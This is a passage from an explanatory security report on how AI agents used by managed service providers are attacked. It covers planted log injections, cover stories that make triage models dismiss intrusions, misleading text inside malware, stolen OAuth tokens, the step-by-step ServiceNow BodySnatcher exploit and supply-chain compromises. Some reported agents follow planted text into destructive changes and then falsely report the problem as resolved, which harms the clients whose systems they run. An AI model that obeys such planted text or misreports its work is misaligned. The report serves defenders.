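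LogJack is also limited because Shah wrote all the attack texts himself and recognised dangerous commands by fixed patterns that he had not validated. He also placed the texts directly in the cloud records. An outsider could probably get a short note into an error log, but would find it harder to deliver a complete fake incident report.

### Shell access in the laboratory and in products

The AIOpsDoom agents could use a shell, which accepts any command the operating system understands, and LogJack's tools accepted any shell or cloud command. Shah therefore describes his results as an upper bound on the impact for products with narrower tools. For example, an agent that can only read logs can't give an account administrator rights, even if a log contains instructions to do so.

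This argument applies less to AIOpsDoom, which counted recommendations. An agent that cannot change a system can still persuade a technician to change it. For this reason, Pasquini and colleagues made their fixes look like common repairs. The most successful fix was returning to an older version, at 93%, probably because technicians often do this when an update causes trouble.

MSP products lie between the two extremes. For example, Atera's Robin can run remote commands, while Microsoft's alert triage agent cannot run scripts. An agent restricted to a script library can't install software from an unknown source, unless one of the scripts accepts the source as a setting. A false diagnosis could still make it choose a genuine script, such as one that removes a security update, at the wrong time.

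Neither study tested an MSP's tools. The AIOpsDoom applications are cloud services with many components, while a dental practice may have a few Windows machines, a firewall and a website that another company hosts. An outsider can write to fewer logs there, though even a failed login typically records the attempted username, and the hotel site suggests that a single recorded field may be enough for an attack. Narrower tools are also among the few protections that don't depend on detecting the planted text, and the injection detectors in both studies missed most of the planted texts.

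### Planted logs in commercial tools

In December 2024, the security company Tenable reported that Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains and summarises logs in Google Cloud, followed instructions planted in those logs. Google confirmed the finding in January and said in March that it had fixed the problem, according to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025).

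Tenable's *The Trifecta*, which SiliconANGLE (2025) covered on 30 September, describes the test. The researchers sent a web request to a mock victim's cloud service, with the instructions in the header that identifies the browser. They wrote the text so that the log field seemed to end early and the rest looked separate from the entry. When the victim asked Gemini to explain the entry, the summary included a link to a phishing page. The victim could see the planted text only by opening a section called "Additional prompt details". A general question about a malfunctioning service could also lead Gemini to the planted entry.

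Tenable demonstrated only the phishing link. The company suggested that an attacker could also make the assistant search for misconfigured permissions and hide the results in a link. Google's fix stops log summaries from displaying clickable links. That blocks the demonstrated attack, but text planted in a log might still put bad advice into the summary.

By 2026, researchers were attacking agents that could make changes to systems. Tenet Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection against rogue agents, planted fake error reports in Sentry, a service that collects software errors. AI coding assistants at more than 100 organisations then ran Tenet's harmless test code, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026). The figure comes from Tenet itself, but evidence from outside the laboratory is rare. Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June, and Sentry added a content filter.

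In August, Tenet presented a follow-up called Ghostjacking at the DEF CON security conference. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) describes one version that uses Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. Cloudflare's firewall blocks the attacker's request and logs it word for word, including text disguised as a security scanner's finding. When someone asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests, the agent tries to fix the supposed problem by changing the domain's settings, which sends web and email traffic to the attacker. The agent then reports the issue as resolved.

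SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the attack worked in 90% of attempts against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6. The same model had a hijack rate of zero in LogJack. Claude Code has its own instructions and tools, and Tenet measured a different outcome, but the most important difference between the tests is probably how the attack text was prepared. According to SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Tenet had one AI agent write attacks for another, and the attacking agent learned from each refusal which wording the target would accept. Shah used the same texts throughout LogJack. A low score on a fixed set of texts is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist an attacker who can buy the same product and practise on it.

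Tenet attacked two other services without having to provoke an error. It found more than 2,700 keys for the monitoring service Datadog and nearly 2,400 addresses for sending reports to Sentry, all publicly exposed, which let an outsider submit fake errors directly. Sentry's own AI, Seer, read the fake report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. A coding agent relied on Seer's finding and ran the attacker's program, much as one Now Assist agent acted on a malicious ticket that another had read.

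Tenet identified at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies, according to SC Media. Infosecurity Magazine exaggerated the number of exposed organisations by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The figures it cites are the shares that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%), but the domain takeover also requires an agent that can both read the logs and change the domain's settings.

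Another security vendor, Straiker, used the attack to deploy ransomware in its own laboratory. *Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) describes a failed login whose username field contained a fake health alert with a detailed repair plan. An operations agent built on Amazon Bedrock followed the plan and started a program with far more rights than it needed. The researchers used this program to take over the host machine and encrypt the application's files. The agent detected the outage and tried to restore the site, but the ransomware undid its repairs for 20 minutes.

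Arrucha's demonstration is weaker evidence of how easily a false alert can mislead an agent than of the damage that broad permissions allow. By his account, the agent's prompt described the same combination of records that the attacker had planted, and the agent was following its instructions when it applied the fix. He reports no success rate. He blames the agent's configuration, which let it create any program without approval, rather than the model or Amazon's service.

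Agents sometimes detect planted text. The security company Eye Security found that the AI agent OpenClaw copied header values sent by outsiders word for word into logs that it may read when troubleshooting. In a sandbox test, OpenClaw detected the injected text and raised an alert. OpenClaw's developers have since fixed the logging.

Published tests of planted logs seem to cover no models newer than early 2026. The closest evidence for a newer model is an attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash through a forum comment, reported in *SIR*, an August 2026 paper on agents that operate a computer. The comment described a common installation error and suggested a fix for anyone who saw it. The agent ran into the error, applied the fix and deleted the last line of the user's file.

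## Attacks that make AI alert triage dismiss an intrusion

An intruder who wants to stay unnoticed needs the AI system to close the alert or leave the break-in out of its summary. This attack can work even if the system has no tools for making changes, whereas a false diagnosis planted in a log works only if someone acts on it. Microsoft's alert triage agent, for example, cannot run scripts, but it could still hide an intrusion by closing an alert that nobody looks at again.

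An attacker can put misleading text in the same log field that records the attack. Suppose an attacker tries SQL injection on the dental practice's booking page and adds a sentence claiming that the request belongs to an approved test. A triage model that receives the log entry gets that sentence along with the database commands. The provider can't simply withhold the field from the model, because it also contains the evidence of the attack.

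Besides getting alerts closed, attackers may aim to start decoy investigations or stop an agent from reaching any conclusion, according to Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster for the DEF CON security conference. Seymour tested which log fields carry an attacker's text through a production SIEM to the agents that use the SIEM.

### Missed attacks without planted text

Triage models dismiss many undisguised attacks. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues measured this in October with a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026). They replayed four days of recorded computer and network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. An AI agent received one alert at a time and had to search the SIEM for related activity before dismissing the alert or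 escalating it to an analyst.

The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, all with the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. In the simplest, the agent made at most three tool calls before deciding, and it missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The other four were more elaborate and did worse. In the worst, the agent wrote questions to check its decision, answered them and then revised the decision, and it missed 70.2%.

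Many of these misses followed searches that found nothing. The ReAct design, which the AIOpsDoom researchers also attacked, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but only 30.3% when at least one did. The agents tended to close an alert after an empty search, even though the search may have missed relevant evidence. An intruder who leaves few related records may therefore benefit without writing anything for the model to read. Asking an agent to review its own decision didn't help. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

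Tsegai and colleagues then built their own system, AIDA, which missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts with the same model. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second agent challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA may dismiss an alert only if it has found positive evidence of harmless activity or has searched thoroughly enough. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs, and cost about 11 cents per alert.

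The debate between the agents probably contributed little to catching attacks. The third agent overruled the first agent 31 times, each time cancelling a false alarm. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the first agent alone missed the same number of attacks as the full system. The stricter rules for gathering evidence are a more likely reason the system caught attacks, and a provider could adopt those rules without paying for three agents.

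AIDA's low miss rate also depends on the attacks in the sample. Two kinds of automated website scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. The other five came from service scanning and an attempt to gain higher privileges, and AIDA missed four of them. In a second recorded scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA missed only one of 20 attack alerts, but that recording comes from the same family of datasets. The researchers did not test either scenario with text planted to mislead the model.

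In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a single-author preprint dated November 2026, Canale measured how many attacks are missed entirely when a language model triages the alerts. Canale simulated a company with 200 employees and 35 kinds of logs, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. Conventional software first combined weak signals into alerts, then a language model decided whether an analyst would see each one.

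In a two-day run, the conventional stages detected 39 of 73 attacks. The model cut false alarms by about 90%, from 33 a day to about three, which is the benefit providers hope to buy. But Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small, cheap model, also closed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks, and the larger Gemini 4 did the same for 12. As a result, between 31% and 44% of the detected attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue.

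A provider that looks only at the falling number of alerts would not notice this loss. Canale also simulated the response to the alerts. When people reviewed every alert, 76 a day, the defenders contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. When the model could isolate machines and close alerts itself, people reviewed only six alerts a day and the median time fell to 8.9 minutes, but the defenders contained only 17 attacks.

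The simulator contains far more attacks per employee than a real company would see, and it records every system's activity, which few MSP clients can do. The percentages also come from a single run with 39 detected attacks. They give a provider reason to measure its own losses, but they can't be used to estimate those losses.

If an MSP trains its own triage model on years of closed tickets, the model may dismiss types of attack that those tickets don't include. Canale trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on labelled alerts. After one pass of training, it wrongly closed 36% of the attack alerts whose type it had not seen in training. Canale then applied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers, and the share rose to between 43% and 86% across six runs.

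The scoring may explain the rise. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack. Closing the alert earned one point if it was harmless and lost one point if it was an attack, so the expected score was

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

Sending an alert to a person scored nothing if it was harmless and half a point if it was an attack, for an average of 0.5p, where p is the probability of an attack. Closing the alert therefore scored higher on average whenever p was below 0.4, even for an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. Canale regards this explanation as unproven because a fivefold penalty for closing an attack had mixed results. A second pass over the labelled alerts, without reinforcement learning, worked better and lowered the share to 13%.

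### Open orders, false authority and forged structure

In the May 2026 preprint *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang tested what happens when an attacker adds text to the logs. Their attacker has no login to the defender's systems and knows only that a language model will read the logs. The model, OpenAI's small gpt-4o-mini, had no tools and was given one of three tasks: label a log entry, summarise the incident, or recommend a response.

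The researchers generated synthetic logs of common attacks such as SQL injection and password guessing. They appended a text to one field that an outsider could write, such as the web address or the attempted username. They used four kinds of text:

- An open override told the model to ignore its previous instructions and classify the entry as benign.
- False authority claimed, for example, that a SOC administrator had approved the entry.
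- Forged structure imitated the end of the log followed by a finished verdict, so that the attacker's words looked like part of the surrounding system.
- The fourth kind was an override with a prefix that made it look like encoded text.

For labels, a planted instruction succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. For summaries, it succeeded if the model accepted the instruction, left out the attack or concluded that the activity was harmless. For recommendations, it succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation. The table shows the success rates with a bare prompt and with restricted model output, the defence with the lowest average rate. Each rate is based on 120 malicious entries.

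| Planted text | Label, bare prompt | Label, restricted output | Summary, bare prompt | Summary, restricted output | Recommendation, bare prompt | Recommendation, restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open override | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| False authority | 68% | 33% | 49% | 24% | 34% | 20% |
| Forged structure | 17% | 16% | 96% | 38% | 39% | 10% |
| Override disguised as encoded text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

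The open override never changed a label, much as standard injection phrases failed in the AIOpsDoom experiments. However, a simple simulator that Pandey and Bhujang based on earlier research had predicted that the override would succeed 92% of the time. Old measurements can therefore be badly wrong in either direction. A provider that tests its triage tool only with "ignore previous instructions" will get a reassuring result but learn little about how the tool handles other kinds of text.

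Summaries were the easiest to manipulate. Forged structure succeeded in 96% of them with the bare prompt, yet none of these summaries contained an explicit "benign" label. Instead, the model left out the attack, described it mildly or wrote that nobody needed to act. A program that searches the output for wrong labels would miss this, and so would a technician who reads only the summary. Writing a summary also involves more choices than assigning a label, including which details to mention.

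The researchers tried three defences. The first put each log field between tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The third kept the tags but replaced the filter with a fixed form for the answer, such as one of three labels or one of a few prepared sentences. The average success rate across all attacks and tasks fell from 26.6% with the bare prompt to 17.3% with the first defence, 13.2% with the second and 11.8% with the third.

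The averages hide an odd effect of restricting the output on false-authority attacks. These attacks changed 15% of the labels with tags alone but 33% with tags and restricted output, a difference larger than the margin of error. Pandey and Bhujang explain that the restriction applies after the model has already read the claim of authority and given it weight. Restricting the output can keep the attacker's wording out of the report, but the attacker only needs the label "benign", which is still permitted. They also think that forcing the model to choose a label turned some doubtful cases into benign ones, though they did not test this explanation separately.

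gpt-4o-mini is an old and small model, and the logs were artificial. Real logging software shortens and reformats fields, which could damage a planted text or happen to preserve the part that matters. The attackers in this study also had only one try.

In July 2026, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues reported a much higher average success rate, 83.4% across three production models, in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. That average covers four attack goals (hiding activity, raising false alarms, leaking information and taking over the output), so it is not the rate at which models dismissed an attack. They also split the planted text across several log entries, each of which looked harmless to a filter that checks entries one at a time. This version succeeded in 76.4% of cases. It relies on the model reading the entries together, and triage tools commonly give a model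 a batch of related entries for context.

### Cover stories from an attacker who can retry

Canale's simulator shows how much an attacker gains by not giving the model orders. The first test used fixed texts such as "classify as benign", "ignore previous instructions" and a fake tool call. Canale compared each case with an identical one without the text. Even when every field the attacker could write to contained planted text, the text made flash-lite close only one case and keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and sometimes judged the case more severely.

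The second test used an adaptive attacker, a language model that revised its attack after each verdict from the triage model. The verdict was the only feedback it received. It wrote text for fields that an intruder would control anyway, such as a program's name, its command line or the stated reason for using emergency access.

Flash-lite closed 19 of the 46 attack cases without any planted text. With planted text, it closed 22% of the other 27 on the first attempt, 37% within four attempts and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases without planted text. With planted text, it closed 17% of the other 24 on the first attempt and no more within four. Canale's budget allowed only four attempts against Gemini 4, so the models should be compared at four attempts, where the rates were 37% for Flash-lite and 17% for Gemini 4. Fixed rules about which alerts the model may close lowered the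 final rates to 30% for Flash-lite and 8% for Gemini 4.

The successful texts were plausible cover stories. One attacker renamed a debugging program, using the file name to claim that the reliability team had authorised the session for an urgent repair and to cite a ticket number. Another deceived Gemini 4 on the first attempt by giving routine maintenance as the reason for emergency access and adding that the security team had received a message about it.

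Canale's prompt already instructed the models to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. That rule cannot stop the maintenance story because the story is a claim, like a false diagnosis in a log, and contains no instructions. An honest engineer would write much the same words in that field, so a model can treat the story as data and still accept it as true. The prompt also included a correct warning that routine engineering sessions and emergency access during incidents often look suspicious, which makes such a story easier to accept.

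If the model ignored every field an attacker might have written, it would lose much of the information it needs to recognise legitimate work. To verify a claim, it needs a source the attacker cannot write to. An MSP could look up the ticket number in its own ticketing system, but it would also have to check who opened the ticket, because outsiders can open tickets too.

Most attempts at this attack backfired. The models classified the case as malicious in 85% of attempts against flash-lite and 81% against Gemini 4, so an intruder who practised on a provider's live system would raise many alarms. Canale's attacker saw the verdict directly, but an outsider rarely would and might have to infer it from whether anyone reacted.

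An attacker may therefore prefer to practise on a different model from the one the target uses. Canale took 227 texts written against the two Gemini models and tested them on the small Qwen model after its first pass of training. The Qwen model closed 28% of the cases without planted text and between 36% and 40% with it, although nobody had adapted the texts to that model. The increase is modest, but it suggests that a story prepared on one model can work against another.

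### Cover stories inside malware

A suspicious file can also contain text intended for the model that examines it. A program is usually too large for a language model to read whole, so an analysis tool extracts evidence such as readable text, version information and the names of the system functions that the program uses. The malware's author writes much of this evidence. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) names VirusTotal's Code Insight and Microsoft's Copilot in Defender as commercial products in which language models already read such evidence.

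In 2025 the security company Check Point documented Skynet, a malware sample containing instructions meant to mislead AI analysis tools. According to Choi and colleagues, the attack failed because the instructions were recognisable as an override and the model refused to follow them. Skynet is evidence that malware authors have thought of this attack, but it used the kind of text that fails most often in laboratory tests.

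In a September test, Choi and colleagues at 78ResearchLab in Seoul added a small block of text to real malware without changing the code that runs. In the text, they claimed that the program was the self-test component of a known security product and explained, in the style of release notes, why such a product would monitor files, inspect other programs and send reports to a server. They also adjusted the version number, date and file size to match the product.

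Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 35 of 50 malicious Windows programs as malicious. The cover story changed 30 of those 35 verdicts to benign, while open overrides changed none. The story worked because it fitted the evidence. In a comparison of simpler versions, claiming that the file was an academic sample changed 40% of the verdicts, claiming it was an authorised security test changed 51%, and claiming it was a security product's self-test changed 83%. Security products do record keystrokes, take screenshots and start automatically, so the self-test claim explains the features that made the file suspicious.

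The same method was less effective on 40 malicious Linux programs, of which Gemini classified 16 as benign. Many of the programs resembled software for hijacking routers and cameras, and that behaviour is hard to explain as the work of a security product.

Two newer models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, resisted better and never called any of the 35 Windows programs benign. With the cover story, however, GPT-5.5 Pro gave 71% of them a verdict milder than malicious, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave 43%. These shares may exaggerate the effect, because Choi and colleagues chose the programs by Gemini's original verdicts, and the other models may have called some of them merely suspicious even without the cover story. A milder verdict can still matter in a busy SOC, where analysts usually begin with the most severe alerts.

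Such stories may be particularly believable on the machines of an MSP's clients. These machines already run the provider's RMM and security software, so an attacker could present a malicious file as part of that software, which would explain why it runs scripts, watches other programs and contacts outside servers.

Choi and colleagues also tried a better prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told the model that an attacker controls the text inside a file and that it must verify any claims there about the file. The number of malicious programs that passed as benign fell from 29 of 35 in the comparison run to 15. That is a large improvement for a few sentences, but 43% of the malware still passed because the model had only the file itself to check the claims against. The researchers recommend that ordinary software first check the digital signature and tell the model whether the claimed maker signed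 the file. They did not test this step, though signature checks are a long-established technique and do not depend on how persuasive the file's text is.

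## Taking over the AI tool through stolen credentials, flaws and updates

An attacker can use an AI agent's access directly, even if its model ignores every planted instruction. The agent needs credentials for every system it works in, and it runs on ordinary software that a vendor updates. The attacker can steal the credentials, exploit a flaw in the software, or get their own code into an update or add-on.

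Most evidence on planted text comes from laboratories, but attackers have used stolen tokens and tampered updates against real organisations. The best-known targets were a sales chatbot, a coding assistant and a library for calling language models. None of these is an MSP product, but MSP tools also rely on stored tokens and automatic updates.

### Stolen tokens: Salesloft Drift

When a company connects an AI tool to another service, an administrator usually approves the connection once. The service then issues tokens, which are strings of characters that the tool presents instead of a password. Under OAuth, the usual standard for this, an access token expires after a while and the tool uses a refresh token to get a new one. The tool can keep working without anyone logging in again, but a thief who has copied the tokens can use the connection in the same way. Multi-factor authentication doesn't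 prevent this, because the service normally requires the second factor only when a person logs in.

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support cases. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to copy that data. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the thefts in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, written for Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

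The thefts began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The attacker first counted each customer's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported large volumes of records and searched them for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues believe these credentials were the main goal. The attacker deleted the export jobs to hide the theft, but the logs remained.

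Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. This is not a count of confirmed thefts, and Google's advisory gives no total.

The tokens gave access to so many organisations because one supplier's product was connected to all of them. Salesforce accepted the attacker's requests because they came with valid Drift tokens, so the attacker didn't have to find a flaw in Salesforce or break into each customer separately. The damage could also spread beyond Salesforce, since people paste passwords and keys into support cases.

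Salesloft initially said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. But on 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker could read only accounts connected to Drift, not others in the same company, so narrow permissions limited the damage there.

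Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft. Google later advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. Its advisory doesn't explain how the attacker first obtained the tokens.

A vendor of AI agents for MSPs may hold tokens for the ticketing, documentation and cloud systems of many providers. Each provider's tickets may contain the same kinds of secrets as the stolen support cases. If the dental practice's receptionist once emailed the help desk a password for the appointment book, that password may still be in the ticket history, where anyone with a stolen token that can read tickets could find it.

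### Software flaws around the model

An attacker can also obtain a key through a flaw in one of the agent's tools. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes such a case from the company's security tests for clients. A chatbot used a tool for an external task, and the tool was vulnerable to server-side request forgery, the same type of flaw that Google fixed in its MCP Toolbox. The testers exploited the flaw to recover the key the agent used to query service tickets.

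In another test, the chatbot removed malicious code from a chat message before displaying it. But when the testers asked it to summarise the application's log, it loaded the original code into a browser running in the background, which gave them access to other cloud resources. Mandiant reports that basic security gaps in clients' AI systems were more often the pressing problem than new, AI-specific attacks. Mandiant gives no success rates for its tests.

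The best-documented flaw in a service-desk agent is CVE-2025-12420 in ServiceNow. Aaron Costello of AppOmni found it in October 2025 and named it BodySnatcher. According to AppOmni, an attacker without a login could create an administrator account using only an existing administrator's email address and some values that were the same for all customers.

The flaw was in the connection that lets ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, receive messages from outside chat programs such as Slack. The outside program proves its identity with a secret, and ServiceNow then links the person chatting to their ServiceNow account. When ServiceNow extended this connection to AI agents, it shipped the same secret to every customer. It also linked people to accounts by email address, without requiring a password or second factor. Anyone who learned the secret could therefore send messages as any user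 whose address they knew.

Impersonation alone had little effect. The attacker could write to a human support employee in an administrator's name, but the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. The danger came from an internal workflow that could start any active AI agent, even one that nobody had made available in a chat channel, if the impersonated user had permission to run it. ServiceNow also supplied an example agent that could create records in any table, and its identifier was the same for every customer. Costello combined these weaknesses as follows:

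1. The attacker sends a message with the shared secret, an administrator's email address and the example agent's identifier. The message asks the agent to create a user and give it the administrator role.
2. The agent prepares the new user record and asks for confirmation, because its tool runs in supervised mode. The attacker cannot see this question.
3. The attacker waits eight to ten seconds and sends "Please proceed". The agent creates the user, then asks for confirmation before assigning the role, and the attacker sends the same reply again.
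4. The attacker sets a password for the new account through the normal "Forgot Password?" page and logs in as an administrator.

The confirmation step failed because the agent asked the person who had given the order, through the channel the attacker was already using. Such a step can catch an agent's mistakes, but stopping an impostor requires approval from someone else or through a separate login. Atera's setting that makes a script wait for the user's confirmation has the same weakness if an attacker has taken over that user's chat.

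Resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have helped either, because the request appeared to come from an administrator who was allowed to make it, and the agent carried it out as designed.

ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October, a week after Costello reported it, by replacing the secret and removing the example agent. Cloud customers did not have to do anything, but those running ServiceNow on their own servers had to install an update. The public entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed on 12 January. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no known exploitation at that time. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, a copy of the entry with an added risk assessment, also lists no exploitation.

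AppOmni, which also has a commercial interest here, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The shared secret and the missing identity check are old types of mistake, but the AI agent made them much more serious because it could create an administrator account in response to a chat message.

Costello warns that customers may have built their own equally powerful agents. He recommends requiring a second factor when ServiceNow links an outside person to an account, reviewing agents before they go into use, and switching off those nobody needs. He doesn't think requiring single sign-on would have been enough, because the attacker could have told the agent to enable direct login or to open an interface that needs no login.

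### A tampered update to Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an attacker modified the extension, and AWS distributed the modified version to users.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that an attacker obtained an access token for GitHub, the site that hosted the extension's source code. The system that built the extension used this token, which had more rights than it should have had. The attacker used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) dates the change to 13 July.

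The added code contained a prompt that described deleting data and resources as cleanup. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the prompt told the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources, including storage, virtual servers and user accounts. A syntax error prevented the code from running. AWS replaced the credentials, released version 1.85.0 and published its bulletin on 23 July. McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* reports that, according to the company, no customer lost data.

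AWS's release process let the code through, and customers escaped damage because the attacker made a mistake. A filter that checks tickets or logs for injections would not have found the prompt, because the prompt arrived inside the tool. MSPs face the same problem with any AI tool that updates itself. They need to install updates quickly to close flaws like ServiceNow's, but automatic installation also spreads a tampered version quickly.

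### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

In the next large case, the attackers moved from one supplier to another. Applications use LiteLLM, an open-source library and gateway, to call models from many providers, so the machines that run it often hold keys for those providers. In March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public site developers use to install Python software.

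Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the attack to Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March the attackers changed version labels in the repository developers use to run Trivy automatically, making them point to a malicious release. On 23 March they used the same infrastructure to attack KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx. On 24 March LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy without specifying a trusted version, and the malicious code stole the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. PyPI's advisory, which Openwall (2026) reproduced, also attributes the malicious LiteLLM versions to a token exposed through Trivy.

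The attackers then uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys and secrets in the program's settings. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

Forty minutes is long enough to cause harm, because build systems install packages automatically at all hours. Any system set to install the newest version of LiteLLM could receive the malware. People who had never chosen LiteLLM could also receive it if they used an agent framework or MCP server that depended on it. An MSP might therefore have LiteLLM inside an AI product without knowing it. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, was unaffected because it used fixed versions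 of its components.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributes the compromises of Trivy, Checkmarx and LiteLLM to a criminal group it tracks as UNC6780, which calls itself TeamPCP and claimed responsibility. The group used a program named SANDCLOCK to steal Amazon cloud keys and GitHub tokens from build systems, then made money from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. Mandiant responded to numerous incidents connected with the campaign.

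Google also warns that attackers with access to a company's AI systems could use the company's own models and tools to find and copy sensitive data, though it doesn't report that UNC6780 did this. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, the group did steal AI service credentials and proprietary AI data, and used prompt injection against coding assistants and AI-based security scanners. Attackers can therefore combine prompt injection with stolen credentials.

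Developers now add outside software quickly, which is part of the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that Google thinks AI assistants have sped up development and probably reduced scrutiny of third-party packages.

After the March attack, LiteLLM moved its releases to a new build process with isolated environments and stronger checks, and began signing its Docker images. LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 this new process built, signed and published another malicious version, 1.107.0, which contained malware that stole credentials and loaded tools for running code remotely. This time it also reached the Docker registry. LiteLLM has not publicly named an attacker, so there is no basis for attributing the October attack to UNC6780.

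As the October release shows, a valid signature proves only that the holder of the signing key, or a system with access to it, approved the file. An attacker who controls that system can get a valid signature for a malicious file. In both incidents, organisations that stayed pinned to an earlier version avoided the malware. But staying on old versions for long leaves known flaws unpatched, so delaying updates by a few days, except for urgent security fixes, may be a reasonable compromise for an MSP.

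Add-ons can also carry malware. OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent that Eye Security tested, uses add-ons called skills. In February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, found skills that posed as useful automation but contained backdoors and data-stealing programs. Because OpenClaw has broad access to the machine it runs on, a malicious skill can run code and copy local files. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, VirusTotal's Code Insight now checks every skill published on OpenClaw's marketplace. This should catch crude malware, but a malicious skill with a plausible stated purpose might still get through.

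### Why a domain allowlist did not stop a theft

Many companies use a domain allowlist, a list of approved internet domains, to limit where their systems can send data. An allowlist would probably have stopped the March LiteLLM malware from sending out the stolen secrets, because it sent them to an unfamiliar domain. But an allowlist doesn't help when the attacker has an account on an approved domain.

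According to Help Net Security, Mandiant's testers manipulated a client's internal AI assistant that managed code repositories and the systems for building and releasing software. They first convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, then gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled outside the company. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and uploaded them there. Help Net Security doesn't name the model or give a success rate, so the case shows only that the attack is possible.

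The company had approved GitHub's domain because the assistant needed it for normal work. The company's repositories and the testers' repository were both on that domain, so the allowlist permitted traffic to either. A domain filter checks the name of the site, not which account receives the data. The assistant could already read the code, and the testers' token let it write to their account.

To prevent the upload, the company would have had to restrict which GitHub accounts the assistant could write to, or stop it from using a token that someone supplied in conversation. An MSP has a similar gap if it approves a cloud storage service because its clients use it, since an attacker can open an account there too.

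## How one compromised agent reaches many clients

An attacker who takes over a single company's AI agent can reach whatever that company allowed the agent to use. An MSP's agent may have access to dozens of otherwise unrelated companies. The set of systems and clients that one compromise can reach is called its blast radius. For an MSP, the blast radius depends heavily on how the provider has arranged its accounts, tools and stored knowledge.

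### Why a provider's access is concentrated

The provider's RMM server is connected to every managed machine at every client. Technicians need these connections to install an urgent update on several hundred machines at once, but an attacker who controls the server can distribute malware the same way. The RMM program already has administrator rights on each machine, so the attacker doesn't have to break into them one by one. Delegated administrator accounts create a similar risk in cloud services, because one technician's login may work in many client tenants.

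Security software on the client's machines may not stop such an attack. RMM software behaves much like malware, so providers often configure the security software to ignore the RMM software's folders or programs. The security software may then also ignore malware that arrives through the RMM software.

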